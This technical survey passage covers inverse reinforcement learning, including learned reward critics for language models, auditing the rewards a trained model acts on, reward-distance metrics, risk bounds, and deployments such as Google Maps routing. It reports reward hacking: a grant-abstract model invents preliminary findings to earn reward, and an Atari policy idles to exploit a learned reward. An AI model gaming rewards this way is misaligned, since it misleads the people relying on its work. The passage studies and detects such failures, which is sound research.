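Learned critics usually beat SFT, often by a wide margin. The evidence that they can match verified answers is weaker. Bou and colleagues trained their method longer than the baselines, and its leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error.

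The lead on molecular formulas is larger, plausibly because a judge can score a near miss above a wild guess even when every sampled answer is wrong. All three methods use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a model is right 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 66% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward is then the same for every answer, so the model learns nothing from that group. But SFT, which uses no reinforcement learning, did better on this task than either type of reward.

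### How much checking the demonstrations already contain

Several of these tasks have one correct answer, which the demonstrations supply. For multiplication problems, for example, anyone with the correct products can check a model's answers against them. The judge has to learn this rule without being given it, which is impressive, but a developer with such data wouldn't need a judge.

The same issue affects Fanconi and colleagues' results more directly, because their method compares final answers with those in the demonstrations when it labels the critic's training data. When they removed this comparison for a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%. If a demonstration's answer is correct, checking whether the model's answer matches it is equivalent to checking whether the model is correct. Training directly on verified answers beat every version of the learned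 critic in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For training on questions like these, rewarding answers that match the demonstrations would probably have been simpler and better.

The critic is more useful where no reference answer exists, as when a model answers a new question. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised a policy whose training had gone badly to only 55.7%, while the corresponding policy in the table scored 85.8% without selection. Cai and colleagues' critic can also compare samples in a knockout tournament. With 16 samples, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

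### Rewards for individual steps

In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, rewarding every token usually made training less stable. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5-7B model reached 85.8% with a reward from the last token and 38.4% with a reward on every token. The last-token version was the best of their three in seven of nine comparisons. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns step rewards from expert solutions alone, and tests them on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks.

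Step rewards can still help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one operator or number in a correct solution and looked for the largest drop in the reward. Depending on the model, the drop fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

Demonstrations alone can't determine where in a solution the reward belongs, so the critic's ability to locate mistakes must come partly from other information, probably the expert solutions with added errors. For GSM8K, those errors, like those in the test, involved changed operators and numbers, so the test measures how well the critic finds familiar kinds of mistake. A wrong assumption or a missing case could be much harder to locate.

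### Tasks with no single right answer

Writing poems and grant proposals is closer to the problem these methods are meant to solve. Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on expert poems, and GPT-5 preferred its poems to the experts' 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The rewards oscillated during training, although the validation score rose overall.

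Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given the proposals' titles. People who held or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw a real and a generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time for abstracts from the trained model, 44% for the same model before training, and 21% to 37% for three frontier models. A panel of five language models was wrong less often, about 35% of the time.

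These results measure how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones. In its later abstracts, the model based hypotheses on preliminary findings that it must have invented, since it received only a title. Real abstracts often cite preliminary findings, so inventing them earns reward. A developer who wants sound proposals would have to give the judge the actual results to compare with the text, as Bou and colleagues suggest doing next.

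A model can also learn to imitate human output without becoming more accurate on tasks where correctness can be checked. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 human bug fixes. With only a discriminator as the reward, the model learned to make small, human-like edits, but its fixes were no more likely to pass the tests. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. Training on the tests alone produced about the same accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole functions.

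Damani and colleagues also found that a discriminator alone barely improved accuracy on Countdown-Code, where Bou and colleagues reached 87.8%. The two experiments used different models and demonstrations. Judge size and training time probably explain part of the difference, because Bou and colleagues found that both matter on this task. Accuracy was 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and a 32-billion-parameter judge needed about 4,000 training steps to overtake verified answers.

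Discriminators can also rely on superficial clues. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable.

### The learned reward or the sampling

SFT trains on the demonstrator's text, whereas these methods train on text the model generates. A sceptic could argue that this difference produces the gains, and that almost any sensible reward would work equally well.

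Cai and colleagues' experiments are evidence against the strong version of this claim. One of their baselines also trains on the model's own reasoning, but its reward is the probability the model then gives to the expert's answer. It reached 49.3% on DeepMath with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.5% for the learned critic, and only 2.2% on Countdown. They also removed parts of their method one at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the full method scored 41.3% and SFT 35.7%. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the stored pairs from earlier rounds and to 35.9% without reasoning by the critic. Both versions still trained on the model's own samples but scored about the same as SFT.

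Bou and colleagues kept the policy and training settings fixed and changed only the judge. On multiplication, accuracy was 86.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge and 94.9% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so the quality of the reward matters. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds further evidence, because its offline version improves on maximum likelihood without sampling anything during training.

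Sampling also matters, partly because it keeps the reward up to date. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed set of student responses, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning from new samples.

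These tests show that sampling without a good reward is not enough, but they don't measure how much each ingredient contributes to the gain. For tasks with varied correct answers, a useful control would be to run the same reinforcement learning with a reward that simply measures similarity to the expert's answer. If that worked as well, there would be little reason to train a critic.

Several of these papers come from companies, including Microsoft Research, Together AI and Edison Scientific. They report research experiments, not the training of released products.

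### Inferring the reward a model acts on

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator. Developers know what they rewarded during training, but the model may have learned something else. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied maximum-margin IRL to language models to infer the rewards implicit in their behaviour. Many rewards fit the same responses, and a single estimate does not show this.

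In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore infer a distribution over rewards. In their main test, they trained a model with reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired the trained model's 20-token continuations with those of the original model. The inferred reward is linear in features from a fixed text encoder, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The likelihood treats each pair as a choice of the trained model's text over the original's. They process the data in rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

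As a final check, they trained the original model on the average inferred reward. They report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and that the approach also worked for a reward based on helpfulness. This is good evidence that the method can recover a known, fairly narrow goal, but for a model trained in many stages there is no known true reward to compare the result with.

The pairs show only what changed between the two models. If both are equally flattering, flattery never distinguishes their responses, and the inferred reward will omit it. When an auditor has the token probabilities of both models, the formula for $\pi_r$ gives the reward for any response directly, up to a constant for each prompt:

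$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}(x).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the trained model's policy. The formula holds only if the original model was the reference and training reached the optimum. It also gives a number for each response but no explanation, so an auditor would still want a simpler reward that summarises the pattern in those numbers.

*The Alignment Auditor* treats a shrinking posterior as evidence that fewer rewards remain plausible, but its approximate posterior can also shrink because it gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which can't represent a trade-off between weights. Suppose insults and swearing always rise and fall together in the data, so only the sum of their weights can be estimated. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1, each weight should still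 have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The independent approximation gives about 0.1 instead, which would wrongly suggest that the data show how much the model avoids each one.

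## Testing a recovered reward before it is used

An analyst can ask separately whether a recovered reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, whether it is close to her true reward, and whether a policy trained on it is good enough to use. Tests of behaviour take the least effort, so they come first. An analyst can compare the recovered reward directly with the true reward only on benchmarks, where someone has written the true reward down. For a real demonstrator, an analyst can at best bound how much a policy might lose.

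### Reproducing the behaviour

Held-out likelihood is the average log probability that the model gives to choices left out of the fit. The score is hard to interpret without reference points. If the commuter keeps dividing her trips 50%, 40% and 10%, a perfect model scores −0.94 per trip and a uniform guess scores −1.10, only 0.16 lower.

Her fitted reward and a copied policy make the same predictions for trips on the same roads, so telling them apart requires trips under changed conditions, and many of them. If the back road's time fell to 24 minutes and the fitted reward were exactly right, it would take about eighty trips for the data to favour the reward over the copied policy by twenty to one.

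Feature mismatch is the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and those of a policy trained on the reward. It shows which features the policy gets wrong and by how much, for example that it pays too many tolls. Maximum entropy fitting drives this difference to zero on the training data, so the analyst has to measure it on held-out demonstrations. Neither test would have detected the problem with the pooled reward for the two drivers who share a car, because that reward matched their combined trips perfectly.

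Studies of control tasks usually train a policy on the recovered reward and report the policy's score under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why this score can mislead in both directions. A good reward can score badly because the reinforcement learning failed, and a bad reward can score well if its errors don't affect what the policy does in the test. For example, if a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks C above B and A above both, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

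Episode length can also reveal part of the task. In Hopper, where the survival bias may have helped GAIL, a constant reward of 1 per step favours staying up, although it contains no information from the demonstrations. If every episode runs for exactly 1,000 steps, the constant reward gives every policy the same return, so a good score has to come from something the method learned.

### Distance from a known reward

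Expected value difference (EVD) is the return lost, under the true reward $R^*$, by using a policy $\pi$ instead of the best one:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi,R^*)=\max_{\pi'}J_{R^*}(\pi')-J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

The expected value difference (EVD) measures regret directly, but only for one policy in one environment. Suppose the commuter's fitted weights are her true ones, and a method returns $(1,0)$, which ignores tolls. The motorway is the best route under both rewards, so the EVD is zero. When the 15-minute express road with three tolls opens, a route planned with the recovered reward uses it, and she loses the equivalent of ten minutes a trip.

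Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between the rewards themselves, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which requires no policy training. It has three steps.

1. Remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward with
$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws of two states and an action.
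2. Sample transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Report $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

Shaping cancels in the first step because a potential that lowers $R(s,a,s')$ lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount. Positive scaling does not change the correlation. The distance is therefore 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

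The commuter makes only one decision, so the first step just subtracts a constant. With equal coverage of her three routes, the distance between her true reward and $(1,0)$ is 0.14. If the coverage also includes the new express road, the distance rises to 0.46. EPIC can therefore detect a problem before anyone drives on that road, but only if the analyst includes it in the coverage.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of an optimal policy for one reward, measured under the other, is at most

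$$\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\times\text{EPIC distance},$$

where $K$ limits how much more often the optimal policies make any transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound applies to new transition probabilities too, as long as the coverage is adequate. It is far too loose to use as a number. With uniform coverage of a 25-square grid, four actions and a discount of 0.99, $K$ can be as high as 2,500, and the factor multiplying $\lVert R\rVert_2$ and the distance is then 4 million.

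A practical weakness of EPIC is that it draws states independently. On a 10×10 grid, only 3.6% of randomly drawn pairs of squares are one step apart, so EPIC mostly evaluates a learned reward on moves that cannot happen and were absent from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this problem and proposes DARD, a distance that uses the transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case in which the analyst has sampled few of the possible transitions.

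Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that DARD has no regret bound and that impossible transitions can still affect it. Their own family of distances, STARC (standardised reward comparison), also treats two rewards as equal if they have the same average over next states for every state and action.

1. Fix any policy $\pi$, such as a random one, and estimate its values $V^\pi$ under each reward.
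2. Replace each reward with $\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$.
3. Divide each result by its length, and measure the distance between the two.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. It also bounds regret from both sides. Suppose an agent moves from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that the learned reward rates at least as highly. For some constant $U$, the loss under the true reward satisfies

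$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance. Some such change of policy also loses at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. The proofs cover finite environments.

These guarantees hold in one environment at a time. In the earlier example of an action that leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero, but they disagree if the action always leads to $y$. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect. An analyst who plans to transfer a reward should compute STARC with the new environment's transitions, or use EPIC with broad coverage if those are unknown.

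Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in MDPs with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version above, or 0.87 with a different norm. In a continuous arm-reaching task, sampling error was severe. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the true distance is zero. The estimated distance from the original reward was 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order was right, so such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but their absolute values mean little.

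### Retraining from scratch

The most informative test of transfer is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and repeat the training in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues did this in a maze, then moved its wall and trained again. The table gives true returns averaged over nine runs, and EPIC distances computed on a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
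|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were accurate only on the transitions that the first policies made. The cost function that guided cost learning produced for pouring had the same problem. Fu and colleagues had found that state-only AIRL did transfer in this kind of maze, so its success seems to depend on details of training. The comparison between methods is uneven because regression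 and preference comparisons used labels based on the true reward, while AIRL had only demonstrations.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat such tests. It matches the true reward except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the coverage distribution came only from random behaviour and 0.00005 when it came only from the expert. Mixing random and expert behaviour exposed the fault because the agent often got round the wall and then wandered.

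A reward may do well in one changed environment by luck, so it is better to test it in many and report the worst result. Villin and colleagues did this with 1,000 unseen environments. In one setting, the worst shortfall (times 100) was 20 for behavioural cloning, 24 for single-environment IRL and 96 for retraining on a GAIL reward. The poor GAIL result is expected because GAIL's reward goes flat when training succeeds.

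When a reward fails, small diagnostic tasks can help find the reason. *DERAIL* (2020) describes a suite of these tasks, each of which isolates one capability of a reward or imitation learning algorithm. It reports that performance depends heavily on implementation details and that behavioural cloning is fragile. The maze results may also depend on such details, so a different implementation of AIRL might have done better.

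It also helps to inspect the reward itself, for example by plotting it against one input at a time. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, such a plot would have shown that the reward kept rising as the spoon passed the patient's mouth. To reduce the number of rewards to inspect when there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by EPIC distance and inspecting one from each group, since rewards that are close together have similar optimal returns. Agreement among several methods is some evidence for a reward, but methods trained on the same flawed data can make the same mistake.

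### High-confidence bounds on a policy's loss

Outside benchmarks, the analyst can't compute the EVD, because $R^*$ is unknown. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound it using the Bayesian posterior over rewards:

1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the return that the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
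3. Sort the losses and report a high quantile, called the value at risk.

The method requires the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1, because doubling a reward doubles the loss. To account for the finite sample, it reports the 961st smallest of 1,000 sampled losses, instead of the 950th, as a bound on the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. This correction assumes the samples are independent, but successive samples from a random walk resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

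In the commuter example, a toll is again worth either 5 or 15 minutes to her, and the policy is to always take the motorway. The motorway is her best route if the toll is worth 5 minutes, so she loses nothing, but the back road is better by 5 minutes if the toll is worth 15. After ten trips the probabilities are 62% and 38%, so the expected loss is about 1.9 minutes. The 95% bound is 5 minutes, because the probability that the toll is worth 15 minutes is well above 5%.

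An older kind of bound uses only feature counts. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, then under any reward the policy is worse than the demonstrator by at most the largest difference in any feature expectation. The motorway takes 20 minutes and her average is 26.5, a difference of 6.5 minutes, which is the largest for any feature. Saving that time would be a loss only if she enjoyed driving, which is very unlikely given her record. The bound also compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than with the best policy. If a toll is worth 15 minutes, always taking the motorway is only 1 minute worse than her own mixture of routes, but 5 minutes worse than the back road.

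Brown and Niekum tested both kinds of bound in a driving simulator, with one demonstration of safe driving that included random lane changes. They used each method to rank three policies by their possible loss.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right, avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

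The feature-count bound ranked the safe policy last because that policy's lane use differed most from the demonstration's, and collisions are rare by comparison. Value at risk ranked all three policies correctly.

On 200 random grids, the 95% value at risk from one perfect demonstration exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and fell below it in about 2% of cases. A theoretical bound derived from Syed and Schapire's work exceeded the true loss by 143 and would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. The theoretical bound doesn't use a posterior, so it doesn't depend on the posterior being correct.

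### Bounds for Atari games

The random walk used to sample rewards must solve a planning problem at every step, which is infeasible for a video game. Bayesian REX, the version of T-REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoids planning by using ranked demonstrations. It trains a network to produce a few features of the screen, then freezes everything except the last layer of weights, $w$. The total reward of a trajectory is $w\cdot\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of the features over the trajectory. The method computes these sums once, so checking a new $w$ against the rankings takes only a few multiplications. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes.

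To evaluate a policy, the analyst runs it, adds up its features to get $\Phi$, and computes $w\cdot\Phi$ for every sampled $w$. A low quantile of the results is a cautious estimate of the policy's return. This helps expose policies that exploit the learned reward, such as the one that did nothing in Beam Rider and had the highest average predicted return.

Suppose the posterior gives each step of survival an average reward of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A normal game of 3,000 steps then has an average predicted return of 30 and a 5% quantile of about −69. Idling for 100,000 steps has an average of 1,000 and a 5% quantile of about −2,290. The idle policy ranks first by the average but last by the 5% quantile, because its return depends so heavily on a weight that the data barely determine. The paper presents this pattern as evidence that the bounds can help detect reward hacking.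 The check would fail if the posterior gave survival a positive reward with little uncertainty, which might happen if longer games always ranked higher.

### Optimising against the bad tail

A bound can also guide the choice of policy. Brown and Niekum started from the policy for the most likely reward and changed one action at a time to lower the 99% value at risk. In a small grid where one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not how much worse, the resulting policy took a longer route to avoid red squares.

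*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) turns this into a single optimisation, known as BROIL:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

Here $\psi$ is a measure of performance, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is its average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. The user chooses $\lambda$ to set how much the average over the whole posterior matters relative to CVaR.

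Let $\psi$ be the negative of the number of minutes the commuter loses, and let $\alpha=0.95$. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.8, BROIL's policy always takes the motorway, with an expected loss of 1.9 minutes and a worst case of 5. Below that, it divides trips evenly between the motorway and the back road. This split loses 2.5 minutes on average whichever value of a toll is right, so it raises the expected loss by 0.6 minutes but halves the worst case.

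A linear programme solves the problem for small MDPs with known transitions, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous MDPs. The 2020 paper reports better overall performance than methods that consider only the worst case or only the average.

### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot can keep asking for demonstrations until its bound on the loss falls below a level the user accepts. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests two stopping rules, based on normalised regret and on percentage improvement over a baseline policy. In its user study, robots reached the performance people had asked for without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

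The commuter's bound stays at 5 minutes until the probability that a toll is worth 15 minutes drops below 5%, which takes about sixty trips in the recorded proportions. The bound then falls to zero at once because there are only two hypotheses. It would shrink gradually with a continuous range of toll values.

Choosing which demonstrations to request can make this faster. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that requests the ones expected to reduce the value at risk most. This focuses learning on the uncertainty that affects the policy. For example, if the policy would never take the scenic road, there is no need to learn exactly how much the commuter dislikes it.

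### Errors that the bounds do not cover

Every bound of this kind assumes that the true reward is among those the posterior covers. Suppose the commuter doesn't mind paying tolls at all, but dislikes the motorway itself as much as 15 extra minutes of driving. On the present roads, her choices would be the same if she disliked the toll instead, because the motorway is the only road with one. If the council abolishes the toll, the motorway is better by 10 minutes under every sampled reward that penalises driving time, so the bound on the loss from always taking it is zero. She would actually lose the equivalent of 5 minutes a trip. Observing more trips before the change would only narrow the posterior.

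The bounds also depend on the noise model. Brown and Niekum tested them with demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. When the consistency parameter $\beta$ was above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were reliable and tighter than the feature-count bound. With $\beta=50$, they often fell below the true loss because the method treated random actions as deliberate. An analyst who is unsure of $\beta$ can compute the bound for several plausible values and report the largest.

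An approximate posterior can cause the same failure. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true rewards only about half the time, so a quantile of such a distribution would be far too optimistic. Bajgar and colleagues note that QVIRL trains the posterior only where it has data, and recommend adding states the demonstrator didn't visit, since the uncertainty there matters most.

Missing features are harder to deal with, because changing $\beta$ or improving the sampler will not reveal them. The analyst needs an observation that distinguishes the listed feature from unlisted features that could explain the same behaviour, such as the commuter's choice on a day when the motorway is free.

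## Real-world use and its results

IRL has been taken further in some real-world applications than in others. Google learned a reward from its users' trips and tested it in a live service. Other researchers have used partly learned rewards to control a helicopter, a car and ground robots, often over short distances with a person ready to take over. Studies of animals and doctors, like much of the economic work, have mostly analysed existing records.

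### Google Maps: data and scale

Barnes and colleagues modelled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next one. The demonstrations were de-identified trips that people made over two weeks while using Google's navigation. After dropping trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, the researchers used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, compared with about 13,000 trips in the Pittsburgh taxi study. The average car trip in the Google data was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments.

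A reward suits this problem better than a copied policy because every destination defines a slightly different MDP. A table of the policy's choices for every destination would be about 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. Google can also compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast graph search.

To make training practical, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They also compressed the road graph. The computation gives every state as many slots as there are exits at the junction with the most exits, so most slots are empty. Splitting junctions that have many exits into several smaller ones reduces the number of slots. Merging a segment that has only one exit into the next segment reduces the number of states. Together, these steps made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect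 on route quality. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years.

### A planner with a horizon

Maximum entropy IRL considers every possible route to the destination, which is slow on a large graph. Finding only the best route is fast, but it makes no allowance for noisy choices. Barnes and colleagues' method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), uses softmax choice for the next $H$ steps and the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

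1. Find the best route from every segment to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, and call its total reward $v^{(0)}(s)$.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equation $H$ times, $v^{(h)}(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(r(s,a)+v^{(h-1)}(s')\big)$, and take the resulting softmax policy.
3. From each segment of the recorded trip, follow this policy for $H$ steps and then the best route. Add up the expected visits to each road.
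4. Repeat the count with the driver's actual turn in place of the policy's first step. Move the reward along the difference between the two counts, and return to step 1.

With $H=0$, the method is maximum margin planning, provided that the reward includes the margin. With $H=1$, it is the form of Bayesian IRL that estimates only the most probable reward, and with unlimited $H$ it is maximum entropy IRL. In the earlier label-bias example, two of three equally good paths share their first stretch. A planner with $H=1$ predicts that drivers split evenly at the first fork. With $H=2$, it also accounts for the second fork and predicts that two thirds of them take the shared stretch.

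Training with a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and was 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare routes carefully for the next few turns and only roughly beyond that. The gain in accuracy was small, so speed is the better reason to use the method. A finite horizon also avoids the infinite sums that made maximum entropy training unstable.

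### Where the improvement came from

The main baseline chose the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it exactly matched 42.8% of car trips and RHIP matched 49.6%, which Barnes and colleagues report as a 15.9% improvement. For two-wheelers, such as scooters, they report a 24.1% improvement. They had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so that figure appears to come from the nine cities they used for development.

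An exact match is a strict test, since one different segment counts as a failure. The overlap between the suggested and actual car routes rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a relative gain of only about 4%. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its suggestions. This probably favoured the baseline, but it also means the learned reward partly reflects Google's earlier advice.

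In the nine cities, Barnes and colleagues tried four kinds of reward with each method. The linear reward uses features such as travel time, distance and road type, and the neural reward combines them more flexibly. The per-road reward has a separate parameter for every connection in the road graph, about 360 million worldwide. A penalty keeps most of these parameters near zero. The table shows the percentage of car trips matched exactly.

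| Method | Linear | Neural | Per-road | Neural plus per-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% in these cities. RHIP with a linear reward adds 2.8 points, and the richest reward adds another 4.8. The choice of algorithm matters much less. Barnes and colleagues report that RHIP's gain over the next-best IRL method is 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. They call both gains statistically significant, but the p-values, 0.051 and 0.122, are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

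The per-road parameters seem to work partly by correcting the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and the model gave the road a large positive adjustment because drivers kept using it. This correction is useful, but it is closer to memorizing one road than to learning a general preference. If the commuter's three roads each had their own parameter, the fit would reproduce her trips exactly but give no information about a new express road.

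The per-road reward also predicted the range of drivers' choices badly. With maximum entropy IRL, its average negative log-likelihood was 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear reward (lower is better). It was better than the linear reward for choosing one route to suggest, but much worse for estimating how likely people were to take the others.

Preferences also varied by region. In Syracuse, a reward trained in Barcelona matched 9.1 percentage points fewer trips than the local reward did, although rewards trained in Nottingham and Strasbourg did slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own.

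Google also tried the largest model in live A/B experiments, in which different users receive different versions of a service. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes "intuitive wins" for users but doesn't give figures from these experiments or say whether the model became the standard way of choosing routes. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still knew of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

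### A helicopter and an off-road vehicle

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes a small autonomous helicopter that performed aerobatics as well as the expert pilot who demonstrated them, or better. The pilot flew each manoeuvre several times, never perfectly. An algorithm aligned the attempts in time and estimated the path the pilot was trying to fly. A controller then used a model of the helicopter's dynamics, learned from flight data, to plan how to stay close to that path.

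The controller also needed weights for different kinds of deviation, such as errors in position and speed. IRL would normally infer these weights, but in earlier work on the same project, the team found that many of the weights the algorithm tried during learning were unsafe to fly. They instead adjusted the weights by hand, changing those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. The helicopter results are therefore strong evidence for learning a target path and a dynamics model from demonstrations, but weaker evidence for automatic reward inference.

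Learned costs played a larger part in Crusher, a big six-wheeled vehicle built to cross rough country without a driver. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) used example routes to learn how to convert overhead images and onboard sensor data into driving costs for an existing planner. They report that this improved autonomous driving and reduced the work of tuning costs by hand.

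### A car on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested a planner from the self-driving company Motional in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used 182,032 clips of human driving in Las Vegas, about 556 hours in total. They removed lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic at a sensible speed and distance.

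A hand-written program first proposes 50 to 150 paths and speeds for the next few seconds. A safety filter discards any that could lead to a collision if the car ahead braked hard. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters then scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Training uses the maximum entropy likelihood. With so few candidates, the normalising constant is a short sum, so training needs no slow inner loop.

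Phan-Minh and colleagues compared the planner with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, on 3,000 recorded scenes. Even without the safety filter, the learned planner had a lower collision rate (0.003 against 0.005) and stayed about twice as close to the human driver's path. The formula gave a more comfortable ride. Other vehicles in this test replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

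Hand-designed parts did much to keep the collision rate low. In a smaller set of scenes, the rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055 without a feature for the time to a possible collision. It rose to 0.036 when the researchers didn't remove unsafe candidates before choosing the one closest to the human's path as the training example.

On the Strip itself, the car drove 8.8 of 11 miles autonomously without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Without the filter, the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. The test rules required all the other takeovers, in places such as construction zones. These results show that the planner could handle heavy traffic, but 15.7 autonomous miles are far too few to measure its safety, and no other planner drove the route for comparison.

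### Robots on pavements and among pedestrians

More recently, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) used far less driving data in *CRESTE*, training a small wheeled robot on three hours of demonstrations to follow pavements, paths and crossings without a detailed map. Large pretrained vision models supplied the training signal for a network that turns camera and depth data into a map of objects, surfaces and heights. They then used IRL to learn a reward over that map.

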